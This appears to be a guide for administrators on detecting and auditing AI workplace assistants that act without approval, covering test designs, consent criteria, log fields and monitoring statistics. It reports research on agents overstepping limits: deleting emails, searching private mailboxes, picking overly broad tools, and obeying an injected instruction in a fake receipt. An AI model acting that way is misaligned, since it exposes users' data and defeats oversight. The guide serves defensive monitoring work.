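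In a staged rollout like Microsoft's, two users with the same version and settings can get different behavior. This makes versions harder to compare, but it also helps administrators catch a change before it reaches everyone. If two test accounts with identical settings behave differently on the same day, a rollout may be under way, and the administrator can investigate.

A single test account will often miss the early stage of a rollout. If the vendor has switched a feature on for a random 10% of accounts, one test account has a 10% chance of having it, whereas the chance that at least one of ten accounts has it is 65%. Vendors may instead start with customers who signed up for early access, in which case the test accounts need the same status as the employees they represent.

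### Testing whether a feature acts or asks

For changes that no document describes, an administrator can run the same test again and again with dummy accounts, which contain invented data and belong to no real person. A test for the calendar assistant needs two, an organizer and an attendee:

1. Record the date, version and settings of both accounts.
2. Schedule a one-to-one meeting for Tuesday at ten o'clock, then accept another invitation for the same time.
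3. Click nothing, and wait for a fixed period that includes a night.
4. Check both calendars and mailboxes. The assistant's own account of what it did is not enough.
5. If the assistant asks for approval, ignore the question in one run, refuse in another and agree in a third.
6. Reset the accounts and repeat the test.

The fifth step distinguishes behaviors that look alike at first. If the assistant moves the meeting after the organizer ignores its question, it is only announcing its actions and giving the user a chance to object. The question has no effect if the assistant moves the meeting even after the organizer refuses.

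The tester should also look at the calendars before the task ends. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that agents typically carried out a task from start to finish and let the user inspect only the result. A question at the end may look like a request for approval even though the agent has already moved the meeting.

Variations of the test are most informative if they differ in only one respect. *DelegationBench* (2026) uses 48 matched pairs of scenarios to test whether models can identify when to ask. The proposed action might be moving a file to the trash in one scenario and deleting it permanently in its partner. Other pairs vary whether the user requested the particular action, or whether other people will see the result. A tester could likewise compare a private appointment with a meeting that includes a customer. But the benchmark only tests a model's judgment of a proposed action,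 whereas a test with dummy accounts also covers the surrounding software, which may request confirmation or act regardless of that judgment.

If the model decides whether to ask, a few runs are weak evidence that the assistant always asks. *AgentAssay* (2026) points out that an agent can behave differently from one run to the next with the same model, tools and instructions. If the assistant asks in all of ten runs, it might still act without asking in up to about a quarter of runs (the upper limit at 95% confidence). After 100 runs without an exception, that limit falls to about 3%. A tester can create many clashes at once, so 100 runs don't have to take 100 nights. But a single unapproved move is enough to show that the assistant can act without asking.

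*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a fixed set of tests that a company reruns whenever the model, its instructions or its data change. The company compares the results with earlier ones and looks for broken rules, since the exact wording will vary anyway. A customer often can't see when a vendor makes such changes, so it would also have to run the tests on a schedule. Tests cover only the triggers somebody thought of, so an assistant that moves meetings when a flight is late would pass every test described here.

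### When to ask for consent again

Once the comparison has found a difference, somebody has to decide whether it is worth a question. Four kinds of change should require renewed consent:

| Change | Calendar example | What the earlier approval left out |
|---|---|---|
| From reading to writing | The assistant used to find free times and now moves meetings | Any change to the calendar |
| From reversible to irreversible | It used to put old meetings in a trash folder and now deletes them permanently | Mistakes that nobody can undo |
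| From the user's own data to other people's | It used to move private appointments and now moves group meetings | The interests of people who never agreed |
| From approval to none | It used to wait for a click and now moves meetings whenever they clash | Moves that nobody has looked at |

The change to other people's data may also require consent from a different person, such as an administrator.

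These criteria resemble those for asking about a single action, but the threshold for asking should be lower. *SteerBench-Work* (2026) instructs models to ask a person only if an action is materially risky, for example because it is destructive, costly or affects someone outside the organization. The model should continue if it is confident and the action is internal, reversible and free. By that standard, an agent might reasonably move one meeting with a colleague without asking. But consent to a new version covers every later move. If the assistant moves 200 meetings a month, one question to the administrator covers all of them, so the question is worth asking even when each move carries little risk.

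People will still disagree about borderline cases. The three annotators who labeled the scenarios in *DelegationBench* agreed only moderately on whether the model should simply act, with a score of 0.54 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An organization should therefore write down its criteria before the next release, so that the decision doesn't depend on the reviewer.

Too many questions would bring back the habitual approval that they are supposed to prevent. Ameur and colleagues measured how often different rules would ask, using 604 releases of 39 MCP servers from January 2025 to September 2026:

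| The client asks again if | Requests about existing tools |
|---|---|
| Anything in the tool's definition changes | 2,004 |
| The input schema changes | 1,197 |
| The new version may accept more than the old one | 645 |
| Old requests might stop working | 617 |

The last two rules trigger almost the same number of requests, but the compatibility rule triggers them for the wrong changes. It would have silently accepted 412 updates that let an agent do something new, including Desktop Commander's choice of shell. Asking about every change to a definition leads to many unnecessary requests, since 807 of the 2,004 would have concerned only a title or description.

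Even 645 requests may be too many. The 15 third-party servers account for 605 of them, or about two a month per server, so someone using ten such servers would get about 20 a month. Under each of the four rules, users would also be asked about the 907 newly added tools. The researchers didn't study how many of these requests users would find unnecessary, but they concede that 645 "still invite rubber-stamping". They confirmed at least 76 changes to arguments that determine what a tool acts on, where it sends data or how it runs, which suggests that many of the other requests would concern minor matters.

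Automatically picking out the important changes doesn't yet work well enough. Using argument names to guess which arguments mattered reduced the number of requests to 413. But a quarter of the flagged arguments were unimportant, and the method missed at least 40% of the important ones.

An organization can reduce the burden more safely by deciding some cases in advance. ChatGPT's administrators, for example, can enable all new actions for an app, only new actions that read data, or none. Enabling only read actions authorizes a limited class of future changes without asking the administrator about each one. This is still risky, because a new read action might expose salaries or medical appointments. An administrator can also answer once for 500 employees, and a single notice can list all the differences in a release, with the four kinds above at the top and the rest in a log.

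If new behavior starts before anyone answers the notice about it, an unread notice leaves an unauthorized change in place, whereas keeping the old behavior until somebody agrees only delays a feature. Waiting for agreement causes a problem when one update contains both a security fix and a new default, because a customer who postpones the default also postpones the fix. A vendor can avoid this by installing the update for everyone and leaving the new default off for existing customers until they accept it.

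## Monitoring what the assistant does in use

If the assistant moves a meeting because a flight is late, and no test covered that trigger, an administrator can find out only from a record of the assistant's activity. An ordinary request log isn't enough, because the entry for a moved meeting looks the same whether or not anyone approved the move.

### What a log entry needs

An entry that captures the difference needs six fields. Here they are for three moves by the calendar assistant:

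| Field | Move after a click | Move under a standing instruction | Move by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | One-to-one meeting moved from Monday to Tuesday | The same | The same |
| Feature | Clash resolver, with its version | The same | The same |
| Initiator | Person: the organizer clicked "Move" | Event: a clash appeared | Event: a clash appeared |
| Approval | Required; organizer approved at 8:41 | Not required | Not required |
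| Rule relied on | None | Organizer's rule of March 20 | None |
| Result | Moved | Moved | Moved |

The initiator can be a person, an event or a timer, such as one that starts the assistant every night. The result should also cover failed attempts and actions that somebody later reversed.

The last two entries differ only in the rule. The third has neither an approval nor a rule, so a single entry like it justifies an alarm. This alarm works only if the vendor's own default doesn't count as a rule, so the rule field should record who approved the rule and when. If an administrator has approved the default, the field should record that approval.

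Existing logs provide some of the information needed for monitoring. GitHub's *Audit log events for agents* lists four key fields: the action, a marker that an AI agent performed it, the agent's session, and the person who initiated it. None of these fields records an approval or a standing rule. The history view for Outlook's calendar actions might show the instruction behind each action, but Microsoft (2026) left audit logging unchanged, so administrators can't assume that their organization's audit log shows it too.

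### When the log names the wrong person

Many assistants act through the user's own account. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* notes that systems often log these actions the same way as the user's own, and *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) adds that the two then look identical in every later log. Outlook's updates to attendees also don't distinguish the assistant's actions from the user's.

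If the assistant uses employees' accounts, the log cannot reveal that it has started acting without approval. Suppose employees move 300 meetings a week by hand, and the assistant moves another 200 after an employee clicks to approve each one. The log shows 500 moves by employees, and it shows the same after the vendor removes the approval click. This is worse than an empty log, because 200 of the entries now wrongly suggest that an employee decided to move the meeting.

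Microsoft (2025) disclosed that its audit log had contained a mistake of this kind. It had automatically given customers a default policy to protect sensitive Copilot prompts, but had recorded the user as a Microsoft email address instead of "Microsoft Corporation". An administrator who read that entry could have investigated a person who had not made the change.

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) proposes a credential that identifies both the user and the agent, so that the system receiving a request can log both. GitHub already does something similar for code. According to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026), each change by its background agent lists Copilot as the author and the person who assigned the task as co-author, with a link to the session's log. A calendar update could likewise name both the assistant and the organizer.

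A log entry that names both the organizer and the assistant doesn't show whether the organizer approved the action. The same two names would appear whether the assistant moved a meeting after the organizer clicked to approve it or moved it by default. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, therefore requires each entry to identify who requested the action, which agents planned and executed it, and under whose authority. It warns that a summary such as "the agent decided X" erases the difference between a delegated decision and an autonomous one.

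Actions are harder to trace when one agent delegates to another. In an example from *Auditable Agents* (2026), one agent gives a task to a second, which calls an outside service. The log contains the second agent's call but not the first agent's request. The paper proposes measuring the share of actions for which a reviewer can recover the whole chain. That share is probably low in many companies. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* cites a 2026 survey in which only 28% of organizations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their systems. Even when an action can be traced to a sponsor, that person may never have approved it.

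If the log doesn't record which instruction authorized an action, a reviewer can't reliably work it out afterwards. Mishra and Sharad (2026), in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, prove that the same log can fit several assignments of actions to authorizations. Their printed example fails because its two assignments are identical, but the result holds. For example, a user has given a calendar assistant two instructions, "keep my Fridays free" and "move one-to-one meetings that clash", and the assistant moves a clashing one-to-one meeting from Friday to Thursday. Either instruction could explain the move, so if the user withdrew one of them last week, the reviewer can't tell whether the move was authorized. The software therefore has to record an identifier for the instruction when it acts.

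### The unconfirmed-action rate

With complete entries, an administrator can look for individual actions that lack both an approval and a rule. Many logs won't have a rule field, however, and some unconfirmed actions are legitimate because users have written standing instructions. In that case a rate is useful:

$$\text{unconfirmed-action rate} = \frac{\text{changes without a person's approval of that change}}{\text{all changes by the feature}}$$

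Suppose the calendar assistant makes 500 changes a week, and 2% of them have normally been unconfirmed. The administrator should expect 10 unconfirmed changes a week. If each change is independent of the others, the standard deviation, a measure of the usual variation, is

$$\sqrt{500 \times 0.02 \times 0.98} \approx 3.13$$

This week the log contains 24, which is 14 more than expected, or about 4.5 standard deviations. Under these assumptions, chance alone would produce 24 or more in about one week in 10,000.

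The rise needs explaining, but the cause may be harmless. Users increasingly tell software to stop asking, so the administrator should first check whether users wrote new rules that week. If 14 of the 24 changes relied on new rules, users caused the rise themselves. If no rule allowed the changes, the vendor may have changed a default.

A staged rollout can hide such a change in the average. Suppose the vendor gives a new version to accounts that produce 1% of the activity, and 40% of their changes are unconfirmed. The other 99% stays at 2%. The overall rate is then

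$$0.01 \times 40\% + 0.99 \times 2\% = 2.38\%$$

Out of 500 changes, that is about 12 unconfirmed ones instead of 10, a difference nobody would notice. The administrator would need about 12,200 changes, or 24 weeks of activity, before a difference this small reached three standard deviations. By then the vendor would probably have released the new version to everyone.

The same data are much clearer when the administrator looks at the new group alone. The group makes only five changes a week, and typically two of them are unconfirmed. At the old rate, two or more unconfirmed changes out of five would occur by chance in about one week in 260. Even this small group has about a two in three chance of reaching that level in its first week.

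Monitoring therefore has to calculate the rate separately for each feature and each rollout group. Combining features causes the same problem as combining groups, because thousands of approved replies to invitations could hide a few hundred unapproved moves. The vendor may not disclose which accounts are in which group, but an administrator can sort accounts by product version, license and membership in early-access programs. The administrator can also list the accounts that had their first unconfirmed change this week. If many of these accounts share no rule but received the same update, the update is the likely cause.

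### Access that outlasts its use

The rate covers what an assistant has done, but an administrator may also want to know what it could have done at each moment. A review of unused cloud access is too coarse to show this, because it counts a permission used once as used for the whole 90 days, even if the assistant needed it for only a minute.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CreepScope*, measure access step by step. For each step *t* of a task, they compare several sets of permissions:

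- *A<sub>t</sub>* is what the agent can reach at that step.
- *P<sub>t</sub>* is what the step requires.
- *F<sub>t</sub>* is what that step or any later one requires.
- *H<sub>t</sub>* is what earlier steps required.

*Capability-step exposure* counts every permission that the agent can reach but doesn't need at that step, and adds up the counts:

$$\text{capability-step exposure} = \sum_{t} |A_t \setminus P_t|$$

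*Stale exposure* counts only permissions that an earlier step required and that no remaining step will:

$$\text{stale exposure} = \sum_{t} |(A_t \setminus F_t) \cap H_t|$$

The paper works through a task with three steps. The agent reads some data, then changes a configuration, then sends a message, and each step requires one permission. The table shows how many unneeded permissions the agent can reach under three ways of granting access:

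| Step | All three granted at the start | Each granted when first needed, then kept | Each lent for one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Configure | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Message | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| **Capability-step exposure** | **6** | **3** | **0** |
| **Stale exposure** | **3** | **3** | **0** |

Granting permissions only when the agent first needs them halves the total exposure. It does not reduce stale exposure, because the agent can still read during the second step and can still read and configure during the third. Removing stale exposure requires revoking permissions.

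Yu and colleagues then applied the measures to 12 constructed tasks in storage, communication and cloud operations, and added a policy that grants every permission in the domain:

| Policy | Average capability-step exposure | Average stale exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in the domain | 117.33 | 13 |
| Everything the task needs, at the start | 26 | 13 |
| Each permission when first needed, then kept | 13 | 13 |
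| Each permission for one step | 0 | 0 |

These results follow from how the researchers built the tasks. Every step requires exactly one permission, and no two steps require the same one. A task with *T* steps therefore has an exposure of *T*(*T* − 1) if the agent gets everything at the start, and half that if permissions accumulate. Real tasks repeat steps, retry them and branch. The figure of 117.33 also depends on how many permissions the researchers included in each domain. The experiment confirms that the measures work as intended, but it isn't evidence of how much stale access real assistants have.

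The zero in the last row is also an ideal, because the researchers knew in advance what each step required. A real system would have to work that out, and models are poor at judging which permissions a task needs.

In a separate trial, a small model, Qwen2 7B, handled simulated mail. After sending an approved message, it received a fake delivery receipt with instructions to send another message to an outsider. The model tried to send it in all 12 runs with the fake receipt. It succeeded in all nine runs where it still had permission to send, and in none of the three where the permission had expired. It completed the original task every time. The trial covered one model, one task and one attack, so it shows only that expiring permissions can contain such a mistake.

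CreepScope's measures would not show that the calendar assistant had stopped requiring a click before moving a meeting, since the move needs the same access either way. But if a vendor lent write access for one move at a time, and only after a click, a later version that dropped the click would have to get its access another way, and a monitor that tracks permissions could detect that.

### Agents that exceed the task without an attacker

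An assistant can also become an agent without any change to the product, because its model takes actions the user didn't authorize. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, describe a user who asks an agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. It returns a list, but it has already archived several threads and deleted a few messages.

The Authorization Drift Benchmark, introduced in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, measures how often models do this when they have the opportunity. Each of its 648 tasks can be completed by a permitted route that takes some effort, but there is also a tempting shortcut that isn't permitted. For example, an agent that has to draft a follow-up email already has the contact record it needs, but could also search private customer records and a manager's mailbox. No attacker is involved, though the tools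 return details that make the extra step seem natural.

The researchers tested 13 models in 25,207 runs. The most capable models, which completed at least 90% of tasks, took an unauthorized step in 43% to 61% of runs. The model with the lowest rate, 3%, completed only 27% of its tasks. Rates were highest for productivity and workspace tasks, at about 50% across all models.

Most of these steps were avoidable, since at least one run succeeded without overstepping for 86.18% of the tasks analyzed. Agents mostly gathered excess data early in a run and tended to widen the task or continue past its end in the second half. A monitor that examined only the final action would miss the early data gathering.

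The benchmark is a stress test, so its rates don't apply to everyday use. Its automatic filter accepted a task only if a model took a shortcut in at least two of eight trial runs. One of the two models used in those trials later had the highest rate of all, probably in part because the filter favored tasks on which it took shortcuts. A person who checked 20 of the tasks judged the permitted route feasible in only 70% of them. Some of the boundaries are unwritten professional norms, which users may disagree about.

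Zhang and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, on 286 tasks based on documented cases. The agents exceeded their authorization in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. In matched pairs of tasks, the rate was higher under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than under malicious instructions (17.6%), so a monitor designed to find attacks would miss much of the problem. Agents overstepped in 14.0% of the runs where they consulted the user before finishing, compared with 21.6% of the other runs. But the simulated user always refused proposals outside the task, unlike a real user who approves by habit.

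An agent can also stay within its task but use a more powerful tool than it needs. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about a calendar. A tool that only reads the calendar can answer it, but the agent might choose one that can also access email and files.

One study tested 11 models on 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with six tools, three narrow and three broad, any one of which could complete it. Six models used a broad tool in more than 30% of tasks before trying all the narrow ones. The highest rate was 64.9%, for the small model Qwen3-8B, while GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet stayed below 10%.

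The behavior became much more common when the narrow tools failed. The researchers had these tools return temporary errors, such as a lost connection, that had nothing to do with permissions. GPT-5.2 chose a broad tool immediately in 5 tasks, after trying one narrow tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. The researchers interpret this as a loss of confidence in the narrow tools. A lost connection doesn't justify using a tool that can read everyone's mail, though their standard is strict, since a person might also try something else after two failures.

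Training a model to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably reduce its use of unnecessarily broad tools. This training cut one model's score on a test of harmful behavior from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its use of such tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed at tool choice worked better, reducing Qwen3-8B's rate of broad tool use to 27%.

### Separating model behavior from product changes

The customer needs to know whether the model overstepped or the vendor changed the product, because the remedies differ. Turning off a default setting stops behavior the vendor configured, but stopping a model that oversteps takes a firmer limit, such as a tool that won't run unless a user clicks.

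The log often contains enough clues to separate the likely causes:

| Likely cause | Pattern in the log |
|---|---|
| The vendor changed a default | Approval changes from "required" to "not required" for a whole rollout group on about the same date |
| Users wrote standing instructions | Unconfirmed actions name a rule, and start on different dates for different users |
| The model overstepped | The settings are the same as before, and the extra actions go beyond particular requests |
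| A narrow tool failed | Errors from that tool come just before the use of a broader one |

Regularity alone is not a reliable sign of a product change. In the Authorization Drift Benchmark, the three models that overstepped most did so in about 83% to 86% of runs, on average, on tasks where they overstepped at least once. An administrator who saw the assistant search a mailbox every Monday might assume that a developer had programmed it to, when the model was making the same choice each week.

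Timing can also mislead. If the vendor replaces the model, the new one may start overstepping for every customer on the same day. The vendor caused this, but without changing any default, so the log should record the model's version as well as the feature's.

The hardest case to detect is an assistant that asks for approval only because its instructions tell it to. The software never required approval, so the approval field reads "not required" both before and after the assistant stops asking. The vendor may have deleted the instruction, or the model may have ignored it. A customer can repeat the same request on dummy accounts to see whether the assistant still asks, but usually only the vendor can check the instructions.

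The customer should also check whether its own staff caused the change. Microsoft's audit log records when administrators publish, deploy, update or remove Copilot agents or change agent settings, along with the administrator's ID. If the assistant began acting without confirmation an hour after an administrator changed a setting, the vendor probably isn't responsible.

### Permitted calls that add up to an unauthorized result

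A monitor can check every entry correctly and still miss a problem, because calls that are individually permitted can have a combined effect that is not. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) analyzes two ways this happens.

In the simpler case, small disclosures accumulate. Suppose a user lets the assistant share their free times with a customer, but only as needed to arrange one meeting. The assistant shares Monday's free times, then Tuesday's, and continues until the customer has the user's availability for the whole month. Each message looks like ordinary scheduling, but together they reveal more than the user agreed to share.

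The researchers gave a calendar task of this kind to an agent based on the model Qwen3-30B. In 22 of 60 runs, it exceeded the total that the user had consented to. A guard that compared each action with the task's purpose barely helped, leaving 20 violations in 60 runs. A guard that kept a running total prevented every violation and blocked none of 120 harmless runs. Another model, Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit, even without a guard. A monitor can calculate such a total from a log if each entry identifies the user instruction under which the action was taken.

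In the other case, no single run contains anything wrong. A scheduling assistant is allowed to share which times are free, but not why other times are busy. In one run, the busy time is an ordinary meeting, and the assistant offers ten o'clock. In a second run, the same times are free, but the busy time is a confidential interview, and the assistant offers eleven. If the interview caused the difference, the offer depends on information the assistant wasn't allowed to reveal, and someone who knew the pattern could learn about the interview from the offer.

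The rule the assistant may have broken requires it to make the same offers whenever the request and the free times are the same. A single run can't break this rule, so a monitor that checks runs one at a time can only raise alarms about runs that are acceptable by themselves. Pandey and colleagues prove that such a monitor can't detect any violation of this kind without also raising some false alarms. None of the six existing safeguards they examined compares runs.

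The researchers also asked nine language models to judge the two runs step by step. Eight approved every step in all 30 trials, and the ninth objected in three. When the models were shown both runs together, eight found the problem in every trial and the other found it in 17 of 30.

A customer could make this comparison with two dummy calendars that have the same free times but different reasons for the busy ones. The comparison would need many pairs of runs, since a model may choose between two equally good times at random. When the researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 in a similar way, they found no leak in 80 runs. An early analysis had reported one because their program counted a difference in wording, even though the times offered were the same.

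### False alarms, privacy and missing entries

The calculation for 24 unconfirmed changes assumed that the changes were independent, but calendar changes often come in groups. When an employee returns from vacation, one rule may move several meetings in a minute. If unconfirmed changes typically came in groups of three, the standard deviation would rise from 3.13 to about 5.4, and 24 would be only 2.6 standard deviations above the expected 10. An administrator should therefore compare each week with the actual variation in earlier weeks, or count affected users instead of changes.

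Checking each feature and rollout group separately also multiplies the number of checks. Suppose a company runs 200 checks a week, each on 500 independent changes, of which 2% are normally unconfirmed. An alarm set at 20 unconfirmed changes, just over three standard deviations above the mean, would sound falsely about 32 times a year. An alarm set at 24 would sound falsely about once a year but would miss smaller increases. The company could repeat the test on dummy accounts when a check reaches the lower threshold, and wake somebody up only when it reaches the higher one.

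Published research offers little help in choosing a monitor. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* reports that evaluations usually measure how many attacks a defense stops but not how often it flags legitimate behavior. The survey adds that detecting slow changes requires a record of normal behavior across many sessions, which current agent frameworks don't keep.

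Such a record reduces users' privacy. GitHub offers some enterprise customers a stream of Copilot records that contains the full text of requests and responses. The equivalent for a calendar would include medical appointments and job interviews. Even without any text, an employer could learn a lot about people's working habits from a log of who approved what and when.

Monitoring doesn't need most of that content. Mishra and Sharad's proposed system reduces actions to a few verbs, such as read, write and share, and can add the type of resource and its sensitivity. Calculating the unconfirmed-action rate doesn't require meeting titles or messages either. A reviewer checking whether a rule covered a move does need some details, such as the number of attendees, which a company could keep in a separate log for a shorter time and with fewer readers. Tests that depend on why somebody is busy should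 use dummy accounts with invented reasons.

Gaps in the log can make an assistant look either safer or more dangerous than it is. Topedia's *Auditing Copilot agent changes with Microsoft Purview* (2026) reported in February that Microsoft's log of agent administration covered only agents from Copilot Studio, so an empty search result gave no information about other agents. GitHub's filter for agent activity covers the last 180 days, so a company can compare activity with last year's only if it has saved older entries. GitHub also shortens streamed records larger than one megabyte, but it marks them, so a reviewer can tell that something is missing.

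Mishra and Sharad point out that when the approval field is blank, a reader can't tell whether an action had no authorization or the system failed to record the authorization. The field should therefore have separate values for "none" and "unknown", and a report should show how much the unknown entries could change the results. Suppose 450 of 500 changes have complete entries, nine of them unconfirmed, and the other 50 have no approval data. The rate of unconfirmed changes is 2% among the complete entries, but the true rate across all 500 could be anywhere from 1.8% to 11.8%.

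Some changes may have no log entry. An administrator can look for these by comparing the logs with the calendars. If the calendars show 540 changes in a week, but the logs of employees' and the assistant's actions account for only 500, something made the other 40 without leaving a record.
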